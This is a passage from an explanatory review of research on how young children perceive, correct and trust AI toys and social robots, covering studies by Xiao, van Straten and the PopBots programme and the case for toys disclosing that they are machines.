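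The teachers had encouraged some of this testing. They taught a lesson on detecting AI mistakes and gave the children questions about the caterpillar, so the figures don't show how much children would test a toy at home. But a five-year-old in the study by Lovato and colleagues asked four times over three days how paper is made, and a six-year-old, with no lesson to prompt her, taught the speaker her family's names and then kept asking it what they were.

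Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy did not behave as the child had reason to expect. In 36 of them, the toy forgot something or contradicted its own character. Children usually responded by correcting, reminding or rephrasing (48 episodes), and often by repeating or insisting (30). In 17 episodes they checked whether the correction had worked, and in only three did they change the toy's settings and test it again.

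Correcting the toy in conversation had a different effect from changing its settings. Each time, ToyTalk sent the model the saved settings, up to 12 recent messages and a summary of anything older. If a child typed "Your name is Will", the model received that sentence for about six exchanges at most. After that, it received the name only if the summary included it. A name saved in the settings was sent every time. Most of the children treated the toy like a friend, who usually needs to be told something only once. Although they had written its character themselves, they rarely went back to what they had written when it misbehaved.

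There are less worrying explanations. Typing a correction is quicker than opening the settings, and if the settings already had the right name, the child had nothing to change. Changing the settings did not always work, either. One child had made the toy a fisherman, but it denied being one. The child rewrote its purpose, asked "What about now?", found the same problem and rewrote it again. ToyTalk also used a small language model, and a larger one would probably contradict itself less often.

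One lesson may have given the children the false idea that clear instructions stop such toys from making mistakes. Teachers could make the software insert wrong facts into a toy's replies if its settings were vague or contradictory, and the errors stopped once a child had improved the settings. This gave children a reason to check answers and revise their instructions. But the researchers had designed the errors to stop, whereas an ordinary language model can produce made-up facts however carefully someone instructs it.

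Xiao and colleagues had only the designs and the conversation logs, so they could see what children did but not how the children explained it to themselves. The study was also short, and the toys spoke through a website. A child who can hug or shake a talking toy may be even less likely to think about its settings.

### Does knowing change what children see?

Several early attempts failed to show that learning more about these devices can stop children from seeing them as people. Van Straten and colleagues describe three. In one, children still felt companionship towards a robot after researchers had explained how it worked and let them control it. In another, children watched someone program a robot and still credited it with feelings and free will. In the third, whether an adult introduced the robot as a friend or as a machine made no difference to the views children reported.

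Van Straten and colleagues thought that these studies had given children the wrong kind of information. A child can believe that a robot is a machine and also that it has feelings, so hearing that it is a machine changes little. They instead told half of their 144 participants, aged 8 and 9, that the robot Nao could not think, feel, want anything or know that people were there. The other half heard unrelated facts, for example that fairy tales often have dragons in them. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced, and the experimenter interrupted 14 times to give the information.

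The experimenter also demonstrated some of this. Nao asked about a favourite food and could respond only to fries or pancakes, so she had the child answer "pizza". Later she turned Nao round, and it carried on with its back to the child. Nao said exactly the same things in both groups. Another researcher then asked the children to rate it from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| | Heard unrelated facts | Heard what Nao lacks |
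|---|---|---|
| It is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| It is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to it felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I trust it | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to it | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference except the one in closeness was statistically significant. The largest is the least surprising, because the children had just heard an adult say that Nao can't think or be happy, and they may have been repeating the lesson. The fall in trust is more informative, since the experimenter never said that Nao was dishonest or would reveal a secret. It somewhat supports the assumption that children trust a device partly because they see a person in it. However, van Straten and colleagues suggest that some children may have felt that Nao had kept these facts from them. The informed children also still gave Nao 3.89 out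 of 5 for trust, although most barely saw it as alive.

On a nine-point scale from human (1) to machine (9), the informed group placed Nao at 6.00 on average and the other group at 5.03, so even the informed children did not see it simply as a machine. The experimenter had told them that Nao could say only what was in its computer, but not that an assistant in the room was operating it, and most never noticed.

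The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small effect on closeness. In a later experiment from Amsterdam, *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or did not mention it. Children who were told this trusted the robot less and felt less close to it. Their weaker tendency to see the robot as human statistically accounted for at least part of both effects.

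This weakens the case that closeness has nothing to do with believing in a robot's mind. The larger sample may have revealed an effect that was there all along. The result may also depend on who gives the information. A child can treat an adult's statement that Nao has no feelings as a fact about robots, but may hear the same statement from Nao as a new friend explaining that it cannot like the child back. An experiment in which an adult told some children and the robot told others, in the same words, would help to separate these explanations.

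Children can also learn by building. *PopBots* (Williams, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes a programme in which 80 children aged 4 to 6 built, programmed and trained a small social robot with a smartphone at its centre. They added Lego blocks and motors, and programmed the robot by arranging blocks on a tablet. *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (Williams, Park and Breazeal, 2019) examines how such activities affected the way children saw robots.

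*A is for Artificial Intelligence* reports that children who did better on tests of AI knowledge saw robots as people who were smarter than themselves, while children who did worse thought robots were like toys and less smart than themselves. The children with better scores may have been older or more advanced, and older children at the 2017 MIT playtest also tended to rate devices as smarter. But a child who has just taught a robot something also has a good reason to think that it differs from other toys, which don't learn.

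These results are compatible with van Straten's because the two groups of children learned different things. The Dutch children heard a list of what a robot cannot do, while the children in the PopBots programme learned what it can do. Knowledge can make a device seem more or less like a person, depending on what the child learns.

### Should a toy tell children what it is?

The argument for toys that say they are machines is that children judge a device by how it behaves. A toy that chats, jokes and calls itself a friend gives them reasons to believe it has a mind when it doesn't, and a young child has few ways to check. Under a widely cited set of principles for robotics, designers should therefore make a robot's machine nature transparent and not exploit vulnerable users. In response to the usual worry that this honesty would spoil the fun or the learning, Van Straten's *Children and robots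 future friends* (University of Amsterdam, 2021) reports that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the technology. If they do, a toy could offer the benefits of friendship without deceiving anyone.

The later Amsterdam result makes this less certain, since honesty from the robot itself did reduce closeness. That may be welcome in a commercial companion but a drawback in a robot that comforts children in hospital. Some critics of the principles also point out that "deception" is vague and that people may benefit from believing that a robot is alive.

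In 2020, Van Straten and colleagues had the experimenter explain the robot's limits, partly because a robot that describes its own limits seems self-aware, an ability it is supposed to lack. Toys can also contradict themselves about their feelings, as Miko 3 did. Some of the Dutch explanations would be wrong for a generative toy. "Robots can only say what is in their computer" suits a robot with prepared lines, but a child who heard it about Gabbo might conclude that someone had checked every sentence in advance.

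Lower trust is not always an improvement. The trust scale measured whether children thought Nao was honest and could keep a secret. It is useful for a child to become wary of telling a toy secrets, but not to stop believing its correct spellings as well. Telling a child that the toy has no feelings also doesn't explain who can read the conversation. The children in Scotland who said that Alexa was not a person still did not know where their words went.

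A toy could show children how it works as well as tell them. A light could indicate whether the toy is listening, preparing a reply or switched off. Xiao and colleagues suggest showing children which details the toy has saved, which ones the model has made up and whether a correction will last. Andries and Robertson want designers to explain to children, in terms that suit their age, what a device can and cannot do and what this means for privacy.

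Researchers could test whether such designs help by asking children to predict what a toy will know. After a child has told a toy her name, they could ask whether it will still know the name tomorrow, whether her brother's identical toy will know it too, and whether the company will. Researchers could easily check the first two answers with the toys, but they would need the company to supply the third. A child who gets all three right understands a good deal about the toy, even if she has never heard the word "programmed".
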